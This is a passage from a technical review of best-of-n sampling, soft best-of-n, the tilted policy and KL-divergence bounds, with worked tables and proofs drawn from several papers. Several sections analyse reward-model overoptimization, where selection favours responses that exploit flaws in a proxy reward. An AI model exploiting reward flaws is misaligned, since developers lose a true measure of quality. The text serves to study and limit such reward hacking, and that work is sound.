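R² is the share of the variation in the peaks that the fit explains. Peak quality clearly grows much more slowly than √M. Distinguishing √(log M) from log M is harder because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range of M. The differences between the two fits were not statistically significant for the smallest proxy. With exact labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies.

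The team repeated the test with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which changed about a third of the labels. The R² values for √(log M) were 0.95 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for exact labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). They didn't report a noisy-label test for the largest proxy.

They also replaced best-of-n with the tilted policy, which reweights the reference policy by exp(reward/λ) and is what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. They approximated it by giving each of the 8,192 responses a weight proportional to exp(proxy reward/λ), which let them compute the gold reward and KL divergence of the reweighted pool exactly. The R² values were almost the same as for best-of-n. This suggests that the pattern isn't specific to selecting a single response, but they didn't train a policy. A trained policy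 can also produce responses that would almost never appear among 8,192 draws from the reference policy, and the test doesn't cover those.

The fits measure how high the peak is for each M, but the advice to let K grow like log M concerns where the peak is. Two reward models can have the same peak height at very different values of n, so a direct test of the advice would fit the location of the peak against M.

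The theory and the experiment are less closely connected than the good fits suggest. The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others. If people compare only separate pairs, they learn only which response in each pair is better, and the gain can't exceed σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, however many pairs there are. The experiment used separate pairs and tested on new prompts with new responses, for which the theory taken literally predicts no gain. Any gain there comes from the reward model learning general features of good responses. The theory includes this only through p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how much the suitable responses to different prompts overlap.

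Their gold scores also weren't Gaussian, and were skewed toward low values in the four prompts they examined. That makes the good fit more impressive as an empirical pattern, but makes it less clear that the theory explains it. They name human preferences and trained policies as the next things to test.

### Sampling until a response scores high enough

A system can use rewind-and-repeat instead of fixing n, drawing responses until one reaches a threshold score. If each response reaches the threshold with probability w, the method takes 1/w draws on average and has a KL divergence of log(1/w) from the reference policy. It returns a random response from the top fraction w of the reference policy's distribution, so its win rate against that policy is 1 − w/2.

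| Method | Average draws | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| Threshold that 1 response in 16 reaches | 16 | 2.77 | 96.9% |
| Best-of-n at the threshold method's KL divergence (n of about 42.5) | 42.5 | 2.77 | 97.7% |

The threshold method gets more reward than best-of-n for the same compute, but less for the same KL divergence. For small w, a response from the threshold method scores below a fresh response half as often as one from best-of-n with the same average number of draws. Best-of-n needs about e/w draws, or 2.7 times as many, to match the threshold method's KL divergence, and its response then scores below a fresh one about a quarter less often than the threshold method's. Beirami and colleagues reach the same general conclusion and leave open how to design a method that does well on compute, reward and KL divergence.

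Win rates don't measure how often each method returns a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model. In the earlier example, one response in a thousand does this and gets the top score. Best-of-16 and the threshold method both return such a response on about 1.6% of prompts. If n is raised until best-of-n has the same KL divergence as the threshold method, best-of-n returns one on about 4.2% of prompts, because it favors the highest scores while the threshold method treats all responses above the threshold alike.

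The number of draws varies widely around its average. If one response in 16 reaches the threshold, the system stops after the first draw on about 6% of prompts, but on 1.6% it is still drawing after 64. Differences between prompts matter more, because a developer would probably set one threshold for all prompts, and the share of responses that reach it depends on the prompt. On an easy prompt where half the responses pass, the system makes two draws on average and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats. On a hard prompt where one in a thousand passes, it makes 1,000 draws on average and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. The system therefore optimizes hardest on the prompts where the reference policy does worst, and those may be the prompts where a high score is most likely to be an error.

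Limiting the number of draws avoids this problem. The system returns the first response that reaches the threshold, or the best of N draws if none does. The KL divergence of this method is d_n(ε) from Beirami and colleagues' estimator for best-of-n, with n = N and w in place of the probability of the top response. The same expression applies because the system doesn't distinguish between passing responses, so they count as one response with probability w. The KL divergence therefore can't exceed the standard formula's value for best-of-N.

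| Share of responses that pass | Draws, no limit | KL, no limit (nats) | Draws, limit of 64 | KL, limit of 64 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 16 | 16 | 2.77 | 15.7 | 2.70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 62.0 | 3.17 |

Ordinary best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats and uses 64 draws on all three prompts. The limited threshold method comes close to best-of-64 on the hard prompt and saves most of the compute on the other two.

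### Changing n from prompt to prompt

The standard formula gives every prompt the same KL divergence for a fixed n, even when the prompt's responses are so similar in quality that choosing among 64 of them improves the result very little. The threshold method varies the number of draws according to how hard it is to reach a given score, but the developer still has to set that score.

If compute is the only concern, there is a best threshold for each prompt. Suppose one draw costs as much as c points of proxy reward. When the best score so far is b, another draw r improves it on average by E[max(r − b, 0)]. This improvement shrinks as b rises and doesn't depend on how many draws came before, so the system should stop as soon as b reaches the level b* at which

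$$\mathbb{E}[\max(r-b^*,\,0)] = c.$$

With Gaussian scores, the average number of draws depends on the spread of the scores. If the penalty per draw is set so that a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 gets 16 draws on average, a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets about 9 and one with a standard deviation of 2 gets about 29. The average score doesn't matter, so a prompt doesn't get more draws just for being hard.

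This calculation treats the proxy reward as true quality. A prompt's scores may be widely spread because its responses differ in quality, or because the reward model makes larger errors on them. In Yano and colleagues' data, incorrect answers usually had more widely spread scores than correct ones. A system that follows the cost rule would draw the most responses on prompts where large errors spread out the scores, which is where a large n is most dangerous. It would also have to estimate each new prompt's score distribution from the first few draws, which contain little information about the upper tail.

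Yano and colleagues' stopping rule instead guards against overoptimization by ending sampling on a prompt when the incorrect answers seem likely to overtake the correct ones. A system could use this rule together with the cost rule and stop when either condition holds. The cost rule would save compute on prompts where more draws gain little, and Yano and colleagues' rule would end sampling on prompts where more draws raise the score but not the chance of a correct answer.

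## Soft best-of-n and the best possible reward for a given KL divergence

The standard formula gives the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the reference policy, but another policy could reach a higher reward at the same KL divergence. To see how efficient best-of-n is, we need the highest reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. We treat the reward as correct here, so a higher reward always means a better response.

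### The tilted policy

The best policy has a simple form. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by an exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big].$$

This is the tilted policy, and the temperature λ sets the strength of the tilt. A large λ keeps the tilted policy close to the reference policy, and a small λ puts nearly all the probability on the highest-reward responses.

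To prove that this policy is the best one, take any other policy π and average log(π/π_λ) over its responses. Since log(π_λ/π_ref) equals r/λ − log Z_λ, the average works out to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] = \lambda\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log Z_\lambda - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)\Big).$$

Suppose the tilted policy is D nats from the reference policy, and π is at most D nats away. The first term in the brackets is at most D, and the last term lowers the reward unless π is the tilted policy itself. So the tilted policy is the only optimum, and any rival within the same limit loses at least

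$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;\ge\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove both results in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They use the second to show that a policy whose reward is within ε of the best is at most ε/λ nats from the tilted policy.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at the same policy, with the penalty coefficient β as λ.

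### Best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate

If the goal is to beat the reference policy as often as possible, the reward that matters is a response's rank u among the reference policy's responses. Without ties, a policy's win rate is the average rank of its responses. The best policy for win rate is therefore the tilted policy with u in place of r. Gui and colleagues work out its win rate W and KL divergence D, with c = 1/λ:

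$$W = \frac{1}{1-e^{-c}} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad D = cW - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

Like the standard formula, these formulas assume that each individual response is very unlikely. The table compares best-of-n with the highest possible win rate at the same KL divergence.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
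| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |

Gui and colleagues report that the gap is largest at n = 2 and stays under one percentage point. The gap is small because best-of-n is itself a tilted policy. It multiplies the probability of a response by nuⁿ⁻¹ = n exp((n−1) log u), so it is exactly the tilted policy for the reward log u at λ = 1/(n−1). For large n, nearly all the returned responses have u near 1, where log u is almost the same as u − 1. Gui and colleagues therefore describe best-of-n as essentially what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce after a particular order-preserving change to the reward.

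Best-of-n also does well when a few responses carry most of the probability. In a three-response example from Beirami and colleagues, best-of-2 returns the worst, middle and best responses 9%, 72% and 19% of the time, for a win rate of 62.6%. The policy with the highest win rate at the same KL divergence returns them 12%, 65% and 24% of the time, for a win rate of 63.2%. The researchers also observe in their plots that the policies can look very different while their win rates at each KL divergence are strikingly close.

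They also conjecture that the curve through the ideal values, n/(n+1) plotted against log n − (n−1)/n, is an upper bound for best-of-n on every model. If so, a model with a few likely responses cannot beat the ideal curve, even though its true KL divergence is smaller than the formula gives.

With a pass-or-fail reward, best-of-n with random tie-breaking is a tilted policy, so it reaches its pass rate at the lowest possible KL divergence.

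### Where best-of-n loses reward

Average reward is a different goal from win rate, because it depends on how much better one response is than another. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, give an example with three possible responses:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Probability under best-of-2 | Probability under the tilted policy at the same KL |
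|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.75 | 0.016 | 0.563 | 0.629 |
| Middling | 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.340 | 0.214 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 0.820 | 0.098 | 0.157 |

The reference policy has an average reward of 0.086. Best-of-2 raises it to 0.145, with a KL divergence of 0.084 nats. The standard formula gives 0.19 nats, which is too high because it assumes each response is unlikely, and these are not. The tilted policy with λ of about 0.61 has the same KL divergence as best-of-2 and a reward of 0.174, so best-of-2 gets two-thirds of the gain possible at that KL divergence.

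Best-of-2 uses much of its KL divergence to replace poor responses with middling ones, which adds little reward. It only considers which score is higher, so it treats the small gap between 0.016 and 0.164 the same as the large gap between 0.164 and 0.820. The tilted policy barely changes the probability of the middling response and triples that of the excellent one, whereas best-of-2 can at most double the probability of any response.

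| n | KL divergence (nats) | Reward of best-of-n | Reward of the tilted policy at the same KL | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.145 | 0.174 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.239 | 0.318 | 66% |
| 16 | 1.64 | 0.530 | 0.618 | 83% |
| 50 | 2.62 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 99% |

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues plot the same pattern. Best-of-n stays clearly below the optimal curve until n is around 50. By then, a batch usually contains the excellent response, and both policies return it most of the time.

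The three-response example exaggerates the problem by making good responses rare and much better than the rest. With Gaussian scores, best-of-n gets 91% of the tilted policy's gain at n = 2 and 94% at n = 1,000. Even in the three-response example, best-of-2 has a win rate of 59.50%, compared with a possible 59.51%.

The lost reward matters only if the gaps between scores are meaningful. Gui and colleagues prefer win rate because comparisons only show which of two responses is better, so any order-preserving change to the scores would fit the same preferences. But for a developer who trusts the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the gaps show how likely one response is to be preferred to another, and a policy that ignores them loses that information.

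### Why long responses narrow the gap

Yang and colleagues study a simplified language model that draws each token independently from the same distribution, with a reward that adds up over the tokens. For a response of m tokens, they set n = e^(mδ), which allows about δ nats of KL divergence per token. As m grows, the expected reward of best-of-n approaches that of the tilted policy with the same KL budget. Their result on near-optimal policies then implies that the two policies are also close.

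The average reward per token in a long response of m tokens is almost always near its mean. By Cramér's theorem on averages of independent terms, the chance that it is as high as some larger value t shrinks roughly like e^(−mI(t)), where I(t) is the per-token KL divergence of the tilted policy whose average reward per token is t. So the best of e^(mδ) draws typically reaches the average reward of the tilted policy whose per-token KL divergence is δ.

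In an example with ten-token responses and a three-token vocabulary, the average token frequencies of best-of-n are very close to those of the tilted policy even with only about three draws. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the theory to models in which each token depends on earlier ones, and proves that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy, divided by the response length m, goes to zero as m grows.

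This guarantee is limited, since it allows the total divergence to keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than m. The required n also becomes impractical for long responses. At 0.02 nats per token, a 300-token response needs about 400 draws, and a 3,000-token response needs e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. These results help explain why best-of-n does well in practice, but they don't show how close it comes to optimal for a particular n and prompt.

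### The soft best-of-n algorithm

A developer can't sample from the tilted policy directly, because Z_λ is an average over every response the model could write. Soft best-of-n replaces that average with one over a batch:

1. Draw n independent responses from the reference policy.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return response i with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{r(y_j)/\lambda}}.$$

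The last step samples from the tilted policy whose reference policy picks uniformly from the batch. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, trace the same idea to earlier work that chose among candidate tokens instead of complete responses.

Here is how the rule treats the four made-up summaries from the first section.

| λ | Draw 1 (0.3) | Draw 2 (0.8) | Draw 3 (−0.4) | Draw 4 (1.1) |
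|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 4.7% | 0.00003% | 95.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.2% | 30.5% | 2.8% | 55.5% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 26.6% | 21.0% | 28.3% |

As λ goes to zero, soft best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring draw, which is ordinary best-of-n with random tie-breaking. As λ goes to infinity, it picks a draw at random, which is the same as sampling once from the reference policy. If λ stays fixed and n grows, the batch approximates the reference policy's distribution more closely, and soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy.

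Unlike best-of-n, the soft version depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so a developer who switches reward models has to choose λ again. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

Aminian and colleagues describe a procedure that selects each response with exactly the same probability as soft best-of-n. It adds independent random noise to each score and returns the response with the highest noisy score. The noise is λ times a draw from the Gumbel distribution, which a program can generate as −log(−log U) from a uniform random number U. Soft best-of-n is therefore ordinary best-of-n with noise deliberately added to the reward.

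### Why two controls are better than one

Ordinary best-of-n allows only a few values of KL divergence at the low end. When responses are individually unlikely, the KL divergence is zero for n = 1, 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 0.43 nats for n = 3. The formula for best-of-n probabilities also works for fractional n, and Beirami and colleagues use this to draw smooth curves, but they note that it isn't obvious how to sample from such a policy. With soft best-of-n, changing λ moves the policy continuously from the reference policy to best-of-n.

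The second control can also raise the reward without increasing the KL divergence. In the three-response example, soft best-of-4 with λ of about 0.30 has the same KL divergence as best-of-2, 0.084 nats. Its reward is 0.173, compared with 0.145 for best-of-2 and 0.174 for the tilted policy. Given a poor and a middling response, soft best-of-4 picks the middling one only 62% of the time, but given a middling and an excellent one, it picks the excellent one 90% of the time. It therefore uses more of its KL divergence on choices where the rewards differ more, and the extra draws give it more chances to find an excellent response.

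Soft best-of-n takes more compute, since soft best-of-4 uses twice as many draws as best-of-2. It therefore suits a developer who wants to limit KL divergence and has the compute for extra draws. If compute is the only limit and the reward is correct, plain best-of-n gets more reward from the same batch, because it always returns the highest-scoring draw.

### How close soft best-of-n comes to the tilted policy

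Mayrink Verdun and colleagues bound the distance between soft best-of-n, written π_{n,λ}, and the tilted policy with the same λ. The soft best-of-n probability of a response y is

$$\pi_{n,\lambda}(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\frac1n\big(e^{r(y)/\lambda}+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}e^{r(Y_i)/\lambda}\big)}\right],$$

where the Y_i are the other n − 1 draws. The tilted policy has 1/Z_λ in place of the expectation. The average of 1/X is at least 1 over the average of X, so the expectation is at least 1 divided by e^(r(y)/λ)/n + (n−1)Z_λ/n. This gives

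$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{n,\lambda}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}\left[\log\left(\frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{nZ_\lambda}+\frac{n-1}{n}\right)\right].$$

Moving the average inside the logarithm can only increase the right side. Under the tilted policy, the average of e^(r/λ)/Z_λ is 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of e^(r/λ) under the reference policy, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean. The result is

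$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{n,\lambda}) \le \log\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\right).$$

This KL divergence runs from the tilted policy to soft best-of-n and averages over the tilted policy's responses. A small value means that soft best-of-n is a good substitute for the tilted policy. It doesn't measure how much of the KL budget the tilted policy uses, because that depends on the tilted policy's distance from the reference policy.

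For rewards between 0 and 1, CV² is at most (a−1)²/(4a) with a = e^(1/λ), which is less than (a−1)/4. The bound is therefore no more than ε whenever a ≤ 1 + 4nε, or

$$\lambda \ge \frac{1}{\log(1+4n\varepsilon)}.$$

With n = 64 and ε = 0.1, λ must be at least 0.305. In the three-response example, the tilted policy at that λ is 0.55 nats from the reference policy, and soft best-of-64 is within 0.1 nats of the tilted policy. If scores span a range of width w instead of 1, the minimum λ is w times as large.

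| λ, for rewards from 0 to 1 | Draws that guarantee a KL of at most 0.1 nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.305 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 369 |
| 0.1 | about 55,000 |

The rule can't justify ordinary best-of-n, because the number of draws it requires grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

These figures are safe but often far more cautious than necessary. With two equally likely responses, rewards of 0 and 1, and λ = 1, the bound at n = 8 is 0.026 nats, but the exact divergence is 0.0015. Doubling n roughly halves the bound but cuts the exact divergence by a factor of more than four. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues say that the 1/n rate can't be improved and use a two-response model as evidence, but the exact calculation contradicts them in this case.

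They also show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n's average reward falls short of the tilted policy's by at most a fraction M/(M+n), where M = e^(1/λ)/Z_λ − 1. In the three-response example with λ of 0.61, M is about 3.2, so soft best-of-64 gets at least 95% of the tilted policy's average reward.

The approximation gets much harder as responses get longer. In a simple model with independent tokens and a reward that is a sum over tokens, 1 + CV² for the whole response is the product of the per-token values of 1 + CV². If each token contributes a factor of 1.05, a 100-token response has a CV² of about 130, and the bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats only with about 1,240 draws or more. For 200 tokens, the guarantee requires about 164,000 draws.

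Selecting at every token avoids this growth, because each small choice needs only a few draws. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues point out that this requires running the reward model at every step, which may take too much compute. They also stress that real language models don't draw tokens independently and that real rewards almost certainly don't add up this way.

### How far soft best-of-n can move from the reference policy

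Aminian and colleagues bound the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference policy. They use calibrated rewards, which replace each raw score with the response's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. In their experiments, they estimate the ranks from 256 sampled responses per prompt.

Their bound is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{n,\lambda}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

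The proof bounds how much more likely soft best-of-n can make a single response. That factor is n times the average probability of picking the response from a batch that contains it. The other n − 1 draws each score at most 1 lower, so each has at least e^(−1/λ) times the response's weight. The factor is therefore at most n/(1+(n−1)e^(−1/λ)). The KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of these factors, so it is at most the logarithm of this bound.

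When λ is very large, the bound goes to zero, as it should. When n is very large, it approaches 1/λ, so at λ = 0.5 the KL divergence never exceeds 2 nats, however many responses the system draws. The bound is usually far above the true value. When rewards are calibrated and each response is unlikely, Gui and colleagues' formula gives the exact limit for large n. At λ = 0.2, the bound is 5 nats and the true limit is 0.65 nats. At λ = 0.1, the bound is 10 nats and the true limit is 1.30 nats.

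As λ goes to zero, the bound becomes log n, which for large n is nearly one nat above the standard formula. Aminian and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a tighter bound to future work, though they also claim in an appendix that the gap vanishes in this limit.

In the noise version of the algorithm, each response and its noise can be treated as a single draw. Choosing the highest noisy score is then ordinary best-of-n without ties, so its KL divergence is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Discarding the noise cannot increase the divergence, by the data processing inequality, so this standard formula is an upper bound for soft best-of-n at every λ. A developer can use whichever bound is smaller. At n = 64, that is Aminian and colleagues' bound when λ is above about 0.28, and the standard formula's 3.17 nats otherwise.

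Calibration also changes what the algorithm optimizes. Soft best-of-n approximates the policy with the highest average reward when it uses raw scores, and the policy with the highest win rate when it uses ranks. In the three-response example, using ranks would remove the large gap between the middling and excellent responses, and with it most of the advantage over best-of-2.

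## Whether softer or more cautious selection limits overoptimization

A developer with a flawed reward model can limit overoptimization by drawing fewer responses. A different selection rule is useful only if it does better than that, so it should be compared with best-of-n at the n where the gold reward peaks. Almost any gentler rule would look good compared with best-of-n at a very large n.

### Regret of soft best-of-n under a proxy reward

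Aminian and colleagues measure the cost of a flawed reward model as regret, which is the average gold reward of the best possible policy minus that of the policy in use. They express both rewards as ranks from 0 to 1. Let C_gold be 1 divided by the probability that the reference policy writes a response with the top gold reward, and let C_proxy be the same quantity for the proxy reward. At temperature λ, the regret of soft best-of-n is at most

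$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\lambda}\left(\sqrt{C_{\text{proxy}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{gold}}}\right) + \sqrt{2\log\left(1+\frac{C_{\text{proxy}}-1}{n}\right)} + \lambda\log C_{\text{gold}},$$

$$\text{where}\quad \varepsilon_\lambda = \lambda\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(r_{\text{gold}}-r_{\text{proxy}})^2/\lambda}\right].$$

The quantity ε_λ measures the reward model's error. At a very high temperature λ, it is the mean squared error over the reference policy's responses. As λ goes to zero, which gives ordinary best-of-n, it becomes the square of the largest error on any response. Softer selection therefore moves ε_λ from the worst error toward the average. But a softer rule also returns the best responses less often, and the term λ log C_gold, which grows with λ, accounts for this loss.

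This explains why a moderate temperature might help, but the bound is too loose to show that it does. In one of Aminian and colleagues' numerical examples, the top reward goes to 5% of responses, the reward model mislabels 5% of responses, and n is 256. The bound is about 9.3 for best-of-n and 5.2 for soft best-of-n at its best temperature. Regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so both bounds are uninformative. For free text, C_gold is far larger because the reference policy almost never generates the best response.

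They also prove a lower bound on regret, which for best-of-n is

$$\gamma\left(1-\frac{1}{C_{\text{gold}}}\right)^n - \min\left(1,\ n\sqrt{\varepsilon_0}\right).$$

Here γ is the gap between the best and second-best gold rewards, and ε₀ is the largest squared error. If the reward model has no error, the bound shrinks exponentially with n. A single large error makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative, because regret is never negative.

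Aminian and colleagues tested soft selection with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that answered prompts from Attaq, a dataset for finding safety vulnerabilities. GPT-4o judged how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, Beaver 7B, best-of-n got worse at large n (up to 256), and soft selection reduced the loss. The differences were small, though, with plotted scores for the weak model running only from about 0.48 to 0.52 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.50 to 0.85 for the strong reward model, ArmoRM 8B. The researchers picked temperatures from a grid and left a method for choosing them to future work.

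### Finding the peak

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, focus on stopping at the selection strength where the average gold reward peaks. They state a theorem that, for best-of-n and many similar rules, this average can only rise, only fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise as selection gets stronger. Yano and colleagues found the same four patterns.

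The theorem is too general in covering any bounded gold reward. In the earlier example where the reward model adds 10 to one response in a thousand, the gold reward of best-of-n rises, falls, and then rises again, reaching 2.5 at n = 100,000. (Capping the gold reward at ±5 makes it bounded and hardly changes this.) For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion does hold if the gold reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy rank u increases. A developer who finds one peak can't rely on the theorem alone to rule out another.

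The position of the peak has a neat description. Best-of-n returns rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the derivative of the logarithm of this density with respect to n is 1/n + log u. Since log u averages −1/n among the returned responses, the slope of the gold reward is a covariance:

$$\frac{d}{dn}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(n)}}[r_{\text{gold}}] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^{(n)}}\big(r_{\text{gold}},\ \log u\big).$$

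Drawing more samples improves quality as long as, among the responses that best-of-n returns, those with higher proxy ranks also tend to be better. Quality peaks when that association disappears.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the parameter value at the peak. For best-of-n the parameter is n, and for soft best-of-n it is the temperature at a fixed n. If n is so small that no temperature reaches the peak, HedgeTune returns the best available temperature. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy and gold rewards, the same kind of data that a sweep over n requires, so a developer still needs gold labels.

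### Randomizing the number of draws

The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which has one continuous parameter, μ. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the result. All the ranks in a batch fall below t with probability te^(μ(t−1)), averaged over the random batch size. Differentiating gives the density of the returned rank:

$$q_\mu(u) = (\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

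This is close to an exponential in u, the density of the tilted policy when the reward is the rank. Khalaf and colleagues match the two policies on average rank and find that the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy. The table compares win rates at equal KL divergence, calculated from their formulas and the earlier ones.

| Average draws (μ + 1) | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-Poisson | Best-of-n, with fractional n | Highest possible |
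|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 63.2% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 77.2% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Best-of-Poisson gains nearly a percentage point at very small budgets and almost nothing by 16 draws. It also lets a developer set any KL budget, which best-of-n can't do with a whole number of draws. But like best-of-n, it doesn't account for the size of the gaps between scores.

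By 16 draws, best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and the tilted policy for ranks give the ranks almost the same probabilities. If the gold reward depends on the proxy rank, all three reach nearly the same gold reward at a given KL divergence, with about the same peak. Tuning any of them helps a developer avoid overoptimizing, but switching between them does little to raise the peak.

### The dispute over whether best-of-n is suboptimal

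Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues argued in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that best-of-n is statistically suboptimal. They assumed that the reward model has a small mean squared error on the reference policy's responses and judged selection rules by expected gold reward. In this setting, the best guarantee requires a more complicated rule that penalizes moving away from the reference policy, as measured by the χ² divergence (the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1).

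Block returned to the question the following year with a different answer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge rules by win rate under the gold reward. They measure the reward model's error as ε, the chance that the proxy and gold rewards disagree about which of two reference responses is better. Let π* be any policy that a developer would like to match. The win rate of best-of-n falls short of the win rate of π* by at most a constant times

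$$n\,\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The error term grows with n because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Mistakes that affect a fraction ε of ordinary comparisons can therefore affect up to a fraction nε of comparisons involving returned responses. The other term, 𝓔_M, is the share of π*'s probability that remains uncovered if no response can become more than M times as likely as under the reference policy. It shrinks as n grows, so the bound is smallest at some intermediate n.

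Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no rule that uses only samples from the reference policy and their proxy scores can beat the smallest value of Mε + 𝓔_M by more than a constant factor. A well-tuned best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. These results describe how errors scale but don't give a usable n. If a reward model misorders 20% of pairs, the error term at n = 4 already exceeds 1, the largest possible shortfall in win rate.

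The two conclusions are compatible because a rare, severe mistake affects average reward much more than win rate. Suppose gold rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that one response in a thousand is dangerous and has a reward of −1,000. The reward model ranks the ordinary responses correctly but puts the dangerous ones at the top. Best-of-100 then returns a dangerous response on 9.5% of prompts. Its win rate falls from 99% to about 90%, which is still high, but its average gold reward falls from 0.99 to about −94.

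Lower bounds for expected reward also use rare responses with extreme rewards, which Sriraman and Block explain barely affect the win rate. They prefer win rate for much the same reason as Gui and colleagues, which is that developers usually observe only comparisons. Win rate is reasonable for judging which of two chat responses people like, but it is less convincing when some failures are much worse than others, because a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one count as the same loss in a comparison. When rewards are only right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and tuned best-of-n is optimal by both measures.

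Each side's preferred rule can also do badly by the other's measure. Sriraman and Block construct cases where the χ² method has a far larger win-rate shortfall than their own method, and they show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good average reward. They also report that tuned best-of-n mostly beat the χ² method in the 2025 experiments, either on performance or on the number of samples needed. Aminian and colleagues found that the χ² method and soft best-of-n did about equally well on their harmlessness task, but the χ² method took more compute and more tuning.

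### Selecting from the top group

Best-of-n can still overoptimize for win rate when n is too large. To limit this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses, keeping the ⌈N/M⌉ with the highest proxy rewards, and returning one of those at random. When N is at most M, this is ordinary best-of-n. As N grows, it approaches sampling at random from the top 1/M of the reference policy's responses, which is what rewind-and-repeat does when one response in M reaches its threshold. The KL divergence therefore levels off at log M instead of continuing to grow with N.

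The shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + M\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N}.$$

Extra draws now only reduce the bound. Sriraman and Block describe this as provably eliminating reward hacking, but M now plays the role n did. If a developer sets M too high, the system settles on a top group in which the proxy is unreliable, and further draws won't fix it. They say M needs tuning and expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when performance doesn't need to hold up as N grows. Their paper is theoretical, with no experiments.

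This rule can raise the peak gold reward as well as flatten the curve after it. In the example where one response in a thousand gets an undeserved 10 points, best-of-n reaches a gold reward of about 2.28, near n = 140. With M = 100 and many draws, the top-group rule gets about 2.43. It is equally likely to return any response in the top 1%, so it returns an overrated one 10% of the time, however many responses it draws, whereas best-of-n becomes more likely to return one with every extra draw.

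N should be a multiple of M. With M = 100, increasing N from 100 to 101 means choosing between the top two responses instead of returning the best one, which lowers the win rate measured by the proxy from 99.0% to 98.5%.

### A test of soft selection on robots

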